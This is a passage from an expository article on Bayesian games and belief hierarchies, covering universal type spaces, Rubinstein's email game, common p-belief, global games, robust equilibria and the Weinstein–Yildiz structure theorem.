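A type has one probability distribution over the other player's types, so a hierarchy can only be a type if its infinitely many distributions combine into one. Each of them covers only finitely many orders. Suppose firm 1, in the price war, thinks that a doubt first appears in firm 2's beliefs at order 1 with probability 1/4, at order 2 with probability 1/8, at order 3 with probability 1/16, and so on. The probability that there is no doubt up to order n is then

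1/2 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.

No single order gives the probability that there is no doubt at any order. But probabilities are normally countably additive: the probability that one of a sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The terms 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, … add up to 1/2, which leaves a probability of 1/2 that there is no doubt at any order.

One still has to prove that such a limiting distribution exists for every coherent hierarchy. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, did so on the assumption that S is compact, as it is if S is finite or consists of all costs from 0 to 10. If T is the set of all coherent hierarchies, their result for two players in the same position is

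T ≅ Δ(S × T).

The symbol ≅ means a one-to-one correspondence that is continuous in both directions. It pairs each coherent hierarchy with one probability distribution over the uncertain facts and the other player's coherent hierarchies. The hierarchies therefore form a type space themselves, called the universal type space. If a player's own payoff type is private, a full description of the player includes both the hierarchy and the payoff type.

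The construction defines T using only S and the levels built from it, so the formula is a theorem about T. It would be circular as a definition, because T appears on both sides. The set D of all infinite sequences of zeros and ones has a similar formula. Each sequence consists of a first digit followed by another infinite sequence, so D corresponds to {0, 1} × D, but D is defined without this formula.

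A universal space may not exist for other notions of belief. Heifetz and Samet proved that there is none for knowledge, where players know things or don't but assign no probabilities. A player can know that one of infinitely many possibilities is true without being able to narrow them down to finitely many. Finite orders of knowledge therefore don't determine the higher orders, and one can always add another level. Meier (2006), in *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces*, studied probabilities that need to add up only for finitely many events. A universal space exists for them if one suitably restricts the events to which players assign probabilities, but not if every set of states must have a probability.

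The universal type space contains a copy of every other type space over the same S, apart from redundant types. Replacing each type with its hierarchy produces the copy. In the investment game, this gives two hierarchies for each player. They form a belief-closed subset, meaning that each assigns probability 1 to the other player's hierarchy also being in the subset. A type space without redundant types embeds with all its beliefs unchanged. In the version with the coin, the redundant types "willing, heads" and "willing, tails" become the same point.

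The universal space is also complete, meaning it has a type for every possible belief about the facts and the other player's types. The investment game's type space is not complete, because none of its types is certain that the other player is willing. Siniscalchi notes that theorists who study what rational players can believe about each other often need only completeness. For some more complicated kinds of belief, they have constructed a complete type space without knowing whether a universal one exists.

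### Approximation by finite type spaces

Mertens and Zamir also proved that every type space has a finite approximation. For any number N and any margin of error, there is a finite type space in which each type of the original has a counterpart whose first N orders of belief are within that margin of its own. Each type in the finite space is similarly close to one in the original.

This works roughly like rounding. The analyst can sort player 2's types into groups with similar beliefs, keep one type from each group, and give it the probability of the whole group. If only player 2's estimate matters, and it can be any number between 0 and 1, rounding it to the nearest hundredth leaves 101 types. Finer groups keep the error small at more orders of belief.

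The distance between two beliefs depends on how much probability one would have to move to turn one belief into the other, and how far. Someone who is certain that a rival's estimate is 0.401 is therefore close to someone who is certain that it is 0.400, although they assign probability 1 to different numbers. Formally, two distributions are close if continuous functions have nearly the same averages under both.

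Beliefs beyond order N can be completely different. In the price war, a high-cost firm whose beliefs first contain a doubt at the hundredth order is close to one with no doubts, but the doubt leads it to set a low price, whereas a firm with no doubts could set a high one. The theorem therefore guarantees similar beliefs up to a chosen order but not similar behavior.

In practice, analysts have to use small type spaces. *Data as Commodity* describes the universal type space as the correct general answer but useless for computation. *Strategic Type Spaces* (2026) offers a coarser alternative. It replaces belief hierarchies with hierarchies of strategic descriptions, built round by round from the players' best replies. Every Harsanyi type space maps into the resulting space. The coarser space suits an analyst who wants to know what the players might do but does not need every detail of what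 they believe.

### Other constructions

Siniscalchi credits W. Böge with building such a space before Mertens and Zamir. Böge published one construction with W. Armbruster and another with T. Eisele, both in 1979. These papers included the other players' choices of strategy among the things a player is uncertain about, whereas Harsanyi's regress began with payoffs. The mathematics is much the same, because S can contain either strategies or payoffs. The 1979 papers already used the idea of coherence.

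In 1993 Brandenburger and Dekel, in *Hierarchies of beliefs and common knowledge*, gave a more elementary construction that also covers many sets that are not compact. For instance, S could be the set of all real numbers, so costs would not need an upper limit. The construction requires S to be a complete separable metric space. Separable means that some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point of S. Complete means, roughly, that if the terms of a sequence get closer and closer together, they approach a point in S.

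Their proof uses Kolmogorov's extension theorem, a standard result that also gives a probability distribution over infinite sequences of coin tosses from the odds for every finite number of tosses. The proof first matches each coherent hierarchy with a distribution over S and all the other player's hierarchies, including incoherent ones. A player with coherent beliefs could therefore think there was a 10% chance that the other player's beliefs contradicted one another. No type in a type space can believe this, because all the types it considers possible are coherent.

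Brandenburger and Dekel therefore remove every hierarchy that assigns positive probability to the other player's hierarchy being incoherent. They then remove those that assign positive probability to the hierarchies just removed, and so on. The hierarchies that survive every round satisfy common certainty of coherence, and they form the universal type space.

*Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) constructs a similar space for populations too large for any one player to matter. Its players have beliefs about how beliefs are distributed in the population, and the space is compact and has a metric if S does.

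All these proofs need some topology, that is, some notion of which facts in S are close to each other. Heifetz and Samet did without it by collecting the hierarchies of every type in every possible type space over S. The type behind each hierarchy supplies a countably additive limit for the hierarchy's probabilities, so the collection is itself a type space. Every other type space over S maps into it in exactly one way. The space with this property is unique up to relabeling the types, because any two such spaces would map into each other, and the round trip would have to return every type to itself.

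This approach guarantees a universal type space, but the space may leave out some coherent hierarchies. Heifetz and Samet (1999), in *Coherent beliefs are not always types*, construct such a hierarchy from a 1948 example by the mathematicians Erik Sparre Andersen and Børge Jessen. The example uses a shrinking sequence of sets of numbers between 0 and 1. No number belongs to all the sets, yet any measurable set containing one of them has length 1. For every n, there is a probability distribution that describes a random number in the first n sets, and these distributions agree with one another. But no distribution can describe a number in all the sets, because there is no such number. Heifetz and Samet turned these distributions into a hierarchy of beliefs in which every finite part makes sense but which no type can have in full. Their S is a separable metric space, so it must not be complete.

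Economists are unlikely to meet such a set in practice. If the uncertain facts are costs, valuations or levels of demand in the usual ranges, Harsanyi's types represent every coherent hierarchy with common certainty of coherence.

Zoble (2025), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, considers the strategies that remain after repeatedly deleting those that are never a best response. He asks whether a universal type space contains, for each remaining strategy, a type that could rationally choose it under common belief in rationality. It does if the game is finite, or if the payoffs are bounded and continuous and the strategy sets are complete separable metric spaces. For arbitrary bounded payoffs, the answer depends on the axioms of set theory. If the continuum hypothesis holds, meaning that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set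 of real numbers, then in some games a remaining strategy has no such type. Under a different axiom, about the measurability of certain choices, every remaining strategy has one.

### Common knowledge of the type space

Game theorists usually assume that the players commonly know the type space, although Harsanyi's approach allowed each player to have a different list of types in mind. The universal type space leaves no room for such differences. If firm 1 is unsure which types firm 2 considers possible, it is unsure about firm 2's beliefs, and the universal space already includes a type of firm 1 with that uncertainty. Brandenburger and Dekel use this argument to defend Aumann's definition of common knowledge, which assumes that people know how each other's information is organized. This assumption is not restrictive if the states describe the players' beliefs as well as the outside facts,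 and if coherence is common knowledge.

This defense does not extend to a small type space. The investment game has only two types for each player, so the players are commonly certain that a willing player 2 has an estimate of 2/3. Two real investors might lack this common certainty. Heifetz and Samet note that if the players' beliefs do fit the small space, the analyst can use it without loss of generality, because the same beliefs appear in the universal space. It is harder to say whether the equilibria also carry over. Even in the universal space, the players must agree on what S contains and have coherent, countably additive probabilities.

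Requiring a common prior restricts beliefs further than coherence does. In the altered investment game, where a willing player 2 has an estimate of 1/2, the beliefs are coherent but have no common prior. That game still embeds in the universal type space, like the original. Like the game with the bridge and the mine, the universal space as a whole has common priors, but all of them give probability zero to the investors in the altered game.

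Adding redundant types can't give these investors a common prior. If a version with redundant types had one, adding together the probabilities of types with the same payoff information and hierarchy would give a common prior for the version without them. Harsanyi's missing report about player 1 did restore a common prior, but it also changed player 1's second-order beliefs. Player 1 had been certain that a willing player 2 had an estimate of 1/2, and now also considered 3/4 possible.

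## How small changes in beliefs alter predictions, from 1973 on

In 1973 Harsanyi used games with types to defend mixed equilibria, which had long puzzled theorists because a player who is indifferent between two actions has no reason to randomize with the required odds. He took a game with known payoffs and varied each player's payoffs slightly, with only that player knowing by how much. For example, the two high-cost firms in the price war have an equilibrium in which each sets High with probability 1/3. If each firm's profit from High also includes a private amount, drawn independently and uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which a firm sets High when its private amount is above 0.036 and Low otherwise. Neither firm randomizes, but each sets High with probability 0.32, which approaches 1/3 as the private amounts shrink. Harsanyi's purification theorem states that,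 in almost all games, every mixed equilibrium is the limit of such equilibria. The theorem assumes that the private amounts are independent, so a firm learns nothing about its rival's amount from its own. Theorists later allowed players' private information to be correlated, which eliminated many equilibria.

### The email game

In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), Rubinstein asked whether players who almost have common knowledge behave like players who have it. His example resembles a computer science problem in which two generals must attack together but can communicate only through messengers, who may be captured. The version below is about investment, and its payoffs follow those in Morris and Shin's *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (1996).

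Two partners each decide whether to invest in a project that is good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2. If it is good and both invest, each gains M = 1. A partner who invests alone, or who invests in a bad project, loses L = 2. A partner who stays out gets 0. A partner who assigns probability p to success therefore expects p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 from investing, which is at least zero if p is at least 2/3. If it were common knowledge that the project was good, the game would have one equilibrium in which both invest and another in which both stay out.

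Only partner 1 learns whether the project is good. If it is, partner 1's computer emails partner 2's, and from then on each computer automatically answers every email it receives. Each email gets lost with probability 0.1, so the exchange eventually stops. Each partner then sees how many emails their own computer has sent, and this number is their type. The common prior begins as follows:

| Emails sent by partner 1 | Emails sent by partner 2 | Project | Which email got lost | Probability |
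|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Bad | None | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | Good | Partner 1's first | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | Good | Partner 2's first | 0.072 |
| 2 | 1 | Good | Partner 1's second | 0.0648 |
| 2 | 2 | Good | Partner 2's second | 0.0583 |

If partner 1 has sent nothing, they know the project is bad and stay out. If partner 2 has sent nothing, they think the project is bad with probability 0.2 / 0.28, or about 0.71. Even if partner 1 always invested in a good project, partner 2 would expect 0.29 × 1 − 0.71 × 2 ≈ −1.14 from investing, so partner 2 also stays out.

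Partner 1 may have sent one email and received no reply. Either the email got lost (prior probability 0.08) or the reply did (0.072). Given that no reply arrived, the probability that the email got lost is 0.08 / 0.152, or about 0.53. If it did, partner 2 has sent nothing and stays out. Partner 1 therefore expects at most 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2 = −0.58 from investing, and stays out despite knowing that the project is good.

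A partner 2 who has sent one email and heard nothing more is in the same position. That email got lost with probability 0.53, in which case partner 1 is the type already shown to stay out, so partner 2 stays out too. The odds are the same at every later step, because a player's last email gets lost with probability 0.1, while it arrives and the answer gets lost with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. By induction, neither partner ever invests, however many emails arrive.

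When the project is good, the computers send ten emails on average, counting partner 1's first email and the replies. Both partners then usually know that the project is good, know that the other knows, and so on for several steps. With more reliable equipment that lost one email in a thousand, the computers would send a thousand on average, but a partner who got no answer would still assign probability 1/1.999, just over one half, to their own email having been lost.

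The partners would do much better if they could commit to a plan in advance. Suppose they agree that partner 1 will invest whenever the project is good and partner 2 will invest after receiving at least one email. Both then invest with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and partner 1 invests alone with probability 0.08. Partner 1's ex ante payoff is 0.72 − 0.08 × 2 = 0.56. But a partner 1 who receives no reply would want to break the agreement. Morris and Shin conclude that machines are easier to coordinate over an unreliable network than people are, since machines follow the rules they are given.

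The result depends little on the details of the exchange. *Faulty Communication* extends it to messages with more realistic timing and to groups of more than two who meet publicly but never all at once.

### Common p-belief

In the same year as Rubinstein's paper, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a better measure of how close players are to common knowledge. An event is p-believed if everyone gives it a probability of at least p. It is common p-belief if it is p-believed, everyone gives a probability of at least p to its being p-believed, and so on. This condition applies to every order of belief, but p can be less than 1.

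In the email game the relevant value of p is 2/3. Once the first email has arrived, both partners give probability 1 to the project being good. But without a reply, partner 1 gives only probability 0.47 to that email having arrived. It therefore takes a second email for both to believe, with probability at least 2/3, that both believe the project is good. Each further order of belief takes another email. Since the exchange always stops, the partners never reach common 2/3-belief.

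Both partners would invest with probability 0.72, without any binding agreement, if partner 1's computer sent one email and partner 2's never answered. Partner 1 would give probability 0.9 to the email having arrived, and partner 2 would know it had arrived on receiving it. When it arrived, it would therefore be common 0.9-belief that the project is good. Partner 1 would invest because the expected payoff would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. The replies did harm because partner 1 came to expect one and took its absence as bad news.

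To see why common 2/3-belief is enough, suppose each partner invests exactly when it is common 2/3-belief that the project is good. Whenever this condition holds, each partner believes with probability at least 2/3 that it holds, and therefore that the other will invest, so each is willing to invest. Oyama (2018), in *Review on Common Beliefs*, proves more generally that for every strict equilibrium of a finite game, there is some p below 1 at which common p-belief in the payoffs is enough to sustain it, even without a common prior. An equilibrium is strict if each player would lose by switching to another action.

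The theorem requires a finite number of actions. In another example from Morris and Shin, two friends want to meet on a long street, at the open-air bar if the weather is dry and at the restaurant at the other end if it is wet. One of them sees the weather and the other has a forecast, which is right with probability 0.9 in either weather. Each does best to stand at the other's expected position. Suppose the first friend's positions in dry and wet weather are a distance d apart. The second friend's two best positions are then 0.9d − 0.1d = 0.8d apart, and the first friend's best replies to those are 0.64d apart. In equilibrium d = 0.64d, so d is zero and both ignore the weather, although the weather is common 0.9-belief. The same happens with any forecast that is sometimes wrong, even if the weather is common 0.999-belief.

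### Global games

Computers that answer each other's emails forever are a contrived source of doubt, but *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) obtained a similar result from small measurement errors. In a global game, chance draws the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with some noise. *Global Games* (Oyama, 2024) writes player i's signal as xᵢ = θ + κεᵢ, where θ is the true state, εᵢ is a random error and κ scales the noise.

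Suppose investing yields θ if the other player invests and θ − 1 if not, while staying out yields 0. If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, there is again one equilibrium in which both invest and one in which both stay out. Now suppose each player sees only a separate noisy signal of θ. For simplicity, let θ be uniformly distributed over a wide range, and let the signal errors be independent and symmetric. A player with signal x then expects θ to be x on average and thinks the other player's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower than x.

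Players with signals below 0 stay out, because they expect to lose even if the other invests. Now suppose everyone with a signal below some cutoff c stays out. A player with signal c then believes the other will stay out with probability at least 1/2, and so expects at most c − 1/2 from investing. If c is below 1/2, this is negative, so players at the cutoff and slightly above it also stay out. Repeating this argument raises the cutoff from 0 to 1/2. Similarly, players with signals above 1 invest whatever the other does, and the same reasoning lowers a second cutoff from 1 to 1/2. So players invest if their signal is above 1/2 and stay out if it is below. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the same solution.

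This calculation does not depend on κ, the scale of the noise. The game has essentially one solution however small the errors are, but without errors it has two equilibria for every θ between 0 and 1. A player with a signal of 0.4 stays out even if both players would gain about 0.4 each by investing together.

Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two actions each, the surviving equilibrium is the one Harsanyi and Selten call risk-dominant. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to take either action. In the price war, High is a high-cost firm's better price against such an opponent, so the equilibrium in which both firms set High is risk-dominant. In the email game with a good project, investing against such an opponent has an expected payoff of ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −0.5, so the equilibrium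 in which both players stay out is risk-dominant.

Risk dominance also explains what would restore coordination in the email game. Suppose that when only one partner invests in a good project, both lose 2. Investing is then the better choice if the other partner invests with probability at least 0.4, down from 2/3. If partner 1 gets no reply, the probability that partner 2 received the first email is 0.47 from partner 1's point of view. That is enough to make the plan that previously needed a binding agreement an equilibrium.

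Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, identified the logic that these results share. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best response whenever that player believes, with probability at least p, that the others will play their part. The belief potential of an information system is roughly the highest p at which a chain of reasoning can spread from a few types to all of them. If an equilibrium is p-dominant for some p below the belief potential, it is the only one left. In the email game, each link in the chain has probability 1/1.9, and a player stays out if the other does so with probability at least 1/3. Because 1/3 is less than 1/1.9, staying out spreads to every type.

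With more players and actions, the prediction can depend on the noise. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, studied games in which a player has more reason to choose a higher action when others do. They proved that a single strategy profile survives as the noise vanishes, but which one may depend on how the noise is distributed. In that case, an economist who cannot observe the distribution knows only that a unique prediction exists.

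Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested the theory in the laboratory in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). Groups of 15 people repeatedly chose between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option paid 20 points in one half of a session and 50 in the other. The risky option paid Y points if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was drawn from between 10 and 90. In one version, the number of people needed was 15 × (80 − Y) / 100, rounded up, so six were needed when Y was 40. In some sessions everyone saw Y, while in others each person saw a private signal within 10 points of it.

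With a safe payment of 20, the global game solution for vanishing noise is to take the risky option if Y is above about 33, although everyone would gain if all took it at any Y above 20. With a safe payment of 50, these thresholds are 60 and 50. When everyone saw Y, groups settled on cutoffs between the global game solution and the best joint outcome. With private signals, their cutoffs were slightly closer to the global game solution, and their behavior was no more predictable. Raising the safe payment moved the cutoffs in the direction the theory predicts. So global games are a fair guide to how payoffs affect coordination, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that common knowledge makes behavior hard to predict.

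### Robust equilibria

The email game and global games each disturb the players' information in a particular way. In *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, Kajii and Morris (1997) asked which equilibria of a game with known payoffs survive every small disturbance. They defined a nearby game as one with the same players and actions and a common prior, under which it is very likely that all players know their payoffs are the same as in the original game. Otherwise, the payoffs can be anything. An equilibrium of the original game is robust if every game near enough to it has an equilibrium that produces nearly the same distribution of actions.

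Even a game's only equilibrium can fail this test. In an example from Kajii and Morris, three players each choose Heads, Tails or Safe. Safe gives a payoff of 1/4. A player who chooses Heads or Tails gets 1 for differing from one particular opponent, -1 for matching, and 0 if the opponent chose Safe. Player 1's opponent is player 3, player 3's is player 2, and player 2's is player 1. Three players in a circle can't all differ from their opponents, and randomizing evenly gives 0 on average, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose Safe, and it is strict.

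In the nearby game, chance draws a whole number from 0 upwards, with each number slightly less likely than the one before. Players learn only which group of neighboring numbers it belongs to:

| | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8 |
| **Player 2** | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| **Player 3** | 0, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 |

The payoffs are as before, except that in the first group Heads is dominant for player 3 and Tails is dominant for player 2. In the first group, player 1 therefore gives probability at least 2/3 to player 3 choosing Heads, and chooses Tails, which is the best reply if that probability is above 5/8. In the second group, player 2 gives probability at least 2/3 to the number being 1 or 2. Player 1 chooses Tails at those numbers, so player 2 chooses Heads. Player 3 then chooses Tails in the second group, player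 1 chooses Heads, and so on through all the numbers. Nobody ever chooses Safe, although the unusual payoffs can be as improbable as we like.

As that probability shrinks, the six combinations in which the three faces are not all the same become equally likely. These form a correlated equilibrium, because if a mediator drew one of the six at random and privately told each player their part, each would want to follow the advice. Their average payoff would be 1/3, more than they get from Safe. In a nearby game, the players' private information can coordinate them in the same way as the mediator's advice. This is why Kajii and Morris could prove that an equilibrium is robust if the game has no other correlated equilibrium.

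Their other condition uses p-dominance, with a separate threshold pᵢ for each player. An equilibrium is robust if these thresholds add up to less than 1. The proof links the prior probability of an event to the probability that it is common p-belief. Let E be the event that all players know their payoffs to be the usual ones. Then

P(E is common p-belief) ≥ 1 − (1 − P(E)) × (1 − min pᵢ) / (1 − Σ pᵢ),

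where min pᵢ is the lowest threshold and Σ pᵢ is their sum. High-cost firms in the price war each have a threshold of 1/3 for High, so the last fraction is (2/3) / (1/3) = 2. Suppose there is a 99% prior probability that both firms have high costs and know their own. Then, however rumors spread between them, this is common 1/3-belief with probability at least 98%. There is an equilibrium in which both set High at least that often.

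This is consistent with the earlier price war, where a remote doubt made high-cost firms set Low. Each firm there had low costs with substantial probability, so the game was not close to one in which both were known to have high costs. The equilibrium in which both set Low is not robust, because each firm's threshold is 2/3 and the two add up to more than 1. When the thresholds add up to 1 or more, Kajii and Morris can construct information under which an event is almost certain beforehand but never common p-belief.

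Almost every game with two players and two actions has exactly one robust equilibrium. It is the risk-dominant equilibrium if the game has two pure equilibria, and the mixed equilibrium if it has none. Matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, has no pure equilibrium. In a nearby game built like the one above, no type randomizes, but each combination of faces still comes up about a quarter of the time. This resembles Harsanyi's 1973 result, except that the players' information is correlated.

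The condition is hard to meet in large groups. Suppose that ten people each get x if all choose the first option, 1 if all choose the second, and nothing otherwise. Each person's threshold for the first option is 1 / (1 + x), and the ten thresholds sum to less than 1 only if x is above 9.

All these results depend on which nearby games are allowed. Kajii and Morris show that every strict equilibrium survives if the number of states has a fixed upper limit or if the players' signals are independent, neither of which is true of the email game. The favorable results also assume a common prior. If the players' priors differ, each can be almost certain that the payoffs are the usual ones without this ever being common p-belief, even for a low p.

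### Interim correlated rationalizability

So far the players have been in equilibrium. Manea's example in the section on the 1968 theorem showed that rational players who only expect others to be rational may act in many more ways than equilibrium allows. Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris introduced interim correlated rationalizability in 2007 to describe what such players may do.

An action is interim correlated rationalizable for a type if it survives every round of a deletion process that starts with all actions of all types. In each round, a type keeps an action only if it is a best response to some belief about the unknown state, the other players' types and their actions. This belief must agree with what the type already believes about the state and the others' types, and it must give probability zero to actions deleted in earlier rounds. *Interim correlated rationalizability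 in large games* equivalently describes the surviving actions as the most permissive theory of behavior consistent with everyone being rational and believing in the theory.

Beliefs are "correlated" when they connect the others' actions with the state. The following game adapts an example from *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026). Two states are equally likely, and neither player has any information about which one holds. Each player chooses α, β or a safe action that pays 0.6 for certain. In state 1, α and β pay 1 if both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. In state 2, they pay 1 if one player chooses α and the other chooses β, and 0 otherwise. If player 1 thinks player 2's action is independent of the state, player 1 expects at most ½ from α and rules it out. But player 1 may think that player 2 will choose α in state 1 and β in state 2, in which case α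 pays 1 in both states.

Player 2 can't deliberately make their choice depend on the state without knowing the state. But player 1 might still suspect that something connects the two, such as a signal that tells player 2 nothing on its own. Because the definition allows such suspicions, two types with the same belief hierarchy always have the same rationalizable actions.

Global games are also solved this way, by deleting actions round by round without assuming equilibrium. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* proves that if players have more reason to choose a higher action when others do, the equilibrium is unique exactly when every type has a single rationalizable action. This holds even for very large populations and without a common prior.

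### The structure theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, generalized the email game result. For any type and any of its rationalizable actions, there is another type with almost the same beliefs for which that action is the only rationalizable one.

"Almost the same" means close in the product topology, where beliefs must be close up to a chosen order but may differ completely beyond it. Mertens and Zamir's finite approximations measured closeness in the same way. The theorem also needs a richness assumption, which in its simplest form requires each action of each player to be strictly dominant in at least one possible state.

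The email game satisfies only part of this assumption. It has a bad state, in which staying out is dominant, but no state in which investing is dominant, so the chain of reasoning can only lead types to stay out. We can add an excellent state, in which investing pays 1 even for someone who invests alone. A type 0 partner is certain that the project is excellent, and invests. A type 1 partner is certain that the project is merely good and that the other is type 0, and therefore also invests. A type 2 partner is certain that the project is good and that the other is type 1, so the same reasoning applies, and it continues through all later types. A type 100 partner is certain that the project is good, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on for a hundred orders. These beliefs match common knowledge of a good project up to that order, and investing is this type's only rationalizable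 action. The email game has types with similar beliefs for whom staying out is the only rationalizable action.

The proof generalizes this chain. Suppose action a is rationalizable for type t. Then a is a best response to some belief in which each type of the other player takes an action that is rationalizable for that type. Other actions may be equally good for t, so the first step is to break any tie by moving a tiny amount of probability to the state in which a is dominant.

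The other player's types may still have several rationalizable actions, and t's choice depends on which ones they take. So the second step replaces each of these types with a new type that has almost the same beliefs up to order k − 1 but only one rationalizable action, the one t expects. After these replacements, t's beliefs up to order k are almost unchanged, and its only rationalizable action is a.

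The analyst constructs the replacements by the same procedure at one order lower. At the last step, no beliefs have to match, so the analyst can use a type that is certain of a state in which the required action is dominant. Raising k gives types that are closer and closer to t.

Weinstein and Yildiz show that if a type has several rationalizable actions, an arbitrarily small change in beliefs can leave it with only one, and that this prediction then survives any further small change. They also conclude that economists cannot robustly narrow down the set of rationalizable actions with a stricter solution concept, including equilibrium. If a stricter concept excludes an action that is rationalizable for a type, that action is the only rationalizable one for some nearby type. So the only robust predictions are those that hold for all rationalizable strategies, and economists can make these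 without the stricter concept.

The structure theorem is consistent with Kajii and Morris's finding that some equilibria are robust, because it establishes only that a type with a different outcome exists, and that type may be very improbable. Kajii and Morris asked how likely a different outcome is under a common prior. In the investment example with a good project, a partner stays out if the other does so with probability at least 1/3. By the same calculation as in the price war, if the prior probability that both know the project is good is 99%, there is an equilibrium in which both stay out at least 98% of the time. Types who can only invest may have beliefs very close to common knowledge, but the probability that either partner is one of them is at most 2%. An analyst predicting average behavior can often accept that error, but such a type is harder to dismiss when advising a particular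 partner.

The richness assumption is also open to challenge. In an auction, it requires that for every possible bid there is a state in which making that bid is dominant. Bidders may be unsure what an object is worth to their rivals, but they hardly need to consider a rival who would rather pay more than less. Penta (2013) observes that richness means dropping essentially all common knowledge assumptions about payoffs, and that this makes the test unnecessarily demanding in many settings.

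In some settings, though, the negative result holds under much weaker assumptions. Weinstein and Yildiz (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, studied games that the same players repeat forever. By the folk theorem, patient players can sustain a wide range of average payoffs in equilibrium, so economists have looked for reasons to select among them. Weinstein and Yildiz proved that any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they could secure alone are the only rationalizable ones for some nearby types. This is true even if those types are certain that it is common knowledge how payoffs add up over time and how much the players discount the future.

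### Other measures of closeness

Another reply is that the product topology treats very different beliefs as close. The partner who has exchanged fifty emails and the partner with common knowledge have the same beliefs up to dozens of orders, but only the second can expect the other to invest. In 2006 Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris therefore defined closeness by behavior. Two belief hierarchies are close in their strategic topology if, in any game, an action that is rationalizable for one is approximately rationalizable for the other. "Approximately" means that a player may choose an action slightly worse than the best one.

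Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024), in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, connected this idea with common p-belief. An information structure is a common prior over the states and the players' belief hierarchies. The distance between two information structures is the smallest ε such that, under each prior, with probability at least 1 − ε, it is common (1 − ε)-belief that the state and the players' hierarchies are within ε of ones that can occur under both. They prove that this distance generates the coarsest topology in which equilibrium outcomes change continuously. Any coarser topology would treat as close some information structures that lead to clearly different outcomes in some game.

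The two email versions illustrate the difference. As emails become more reliable, the version with a single email approaches common knowledge of whether the project is good, but the version with automatic replies never does. The single email almost always arrives, and when it does, its arrival is almost common knowledge. The distinction disappears in many simpler models. If types are independent, or if there is a fixed finite list of possible types, the new topology is the same as the ordinary one for probability distributions.

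Bergemann and colleagues also prove that any information structure has close approximations with finitely many types, in which no two types of a player have the same first-order belief. Mertens and Zamir's finite type spaces approximated beliefs only up to a chosen order, while the newer approximations also come with a guarantee about equilibrium outcomes.

Measuring closeness by behavior makes predictions continuous, but an analyst still has to know that the model is close to the truth in this stronger sense. Interviews and surveys can measure a few orders of belief at most, so they can't establish approximate common knowledge, which concerns every order. The analyst needs some other reason to assume it, such as a public announcement that everyone saw everyone else hear.

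### When the analyst's model already has types

Kajii and Morris perturbed games with known payoffs, but most applied models have types from the start. Morris and Ui extend the robustness test to these models. They assume an analyst who knows the players' belief hierarchies only approximately, and who doesn't know whether the players also receive signals that correlate their actions without changing their hierarchies.

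In their main example, two players want to match actions in state 1 and differ in state 2, as above but without the safe action. Neither knows anything about the state, so every combination of actions gives each player ½ on average, and every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Now suppose there is a small chance of a third state in which α is dominant for player 1 and player 2 wants to differ. As in the email game, a number n is drawn at random, and each player learns only that it is one of two neighboring numbers, except that player 1 learns n exactly when it is 0. The third state occurs if n is 0, state 1 if n is odd, and state 2 if n is any other even number.

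| Number drawn | State | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Third state | α | β |
| 1 | State 1 | β | β |
| 2 | State 2 | β | α |
| 3 | State 1 | α | α |
| 4 | State 2 | α | β |

Player 1's dominant action at 0 determines the other actions one by one, and the pattern repeats every four numbers. The players always match in state 1 and differ in state 2, so both get a payoff of 1. They do this although, as the third state becomes less and less likely, each of them thinks the two original states are equally likely. No pair of strategies in the analyst's model can produce this result, because those strategies depend only on the players' types, which give the players no information about the state. Therefore, no Bayesian equilibrium of the model is robust.

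Morris and Ui conclude that an analyst in this position should consider a wider set of predictions, in which a mediator may recommend actions. The recommendations may be correlated with each other and with the state, but a player's own recommendation must reveal nothing new about the state or the other player's type. In the example, the only candidate for a robust prediction has the mediator recommend matching actions in state 1 and different ones in state 2, with each player equally likely to hear α or β in either state.

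Their general condition applies to potential games, where one function, called the potential, changes by the amount any player gains or loses by switching actions. The predictions that maximize the potential's expected value form a robust set, and if only one prediction does so, it is robust on its own. In the example, the players have identical payoffs, so their shared payoff is a potential, and the mediator's recommendations achieve its highest possible value of 1.

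Ordinary Bayesian equilibria are more robust in games where each player has a stronger incentive to choose a higher action when the other does. If such a game has a potential and exactly one Bayesian equilibrium maximizes it, that equilibrium is robust. Morris and Ui apply this result to a two-player global game with a finite set of signals and no states in which either action is dominant. In its robust equilibrium, the players always choose the risk-dominant action for the true state, as van Damme and Carlsson found in games where the chain of reasoning starts from extreme states with a dominant action.

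## Equilibria in larger type spaces, from 2003 on

An analyst who isn't sure which types the players consider possible can add extra types to be safe. Suppose the two investors in the original investment game know that each of them is either willing or unwilling. An outsider who doesn't know this adds an "eager" type of player 2, who gains 1 by investing, whatever player 1 does. Neither type of player 1 believes that the eager type exists, so the original types keep all their beliefs. The addition is harmless here, because the eager type invests and the other types have the same three equilibria as before.

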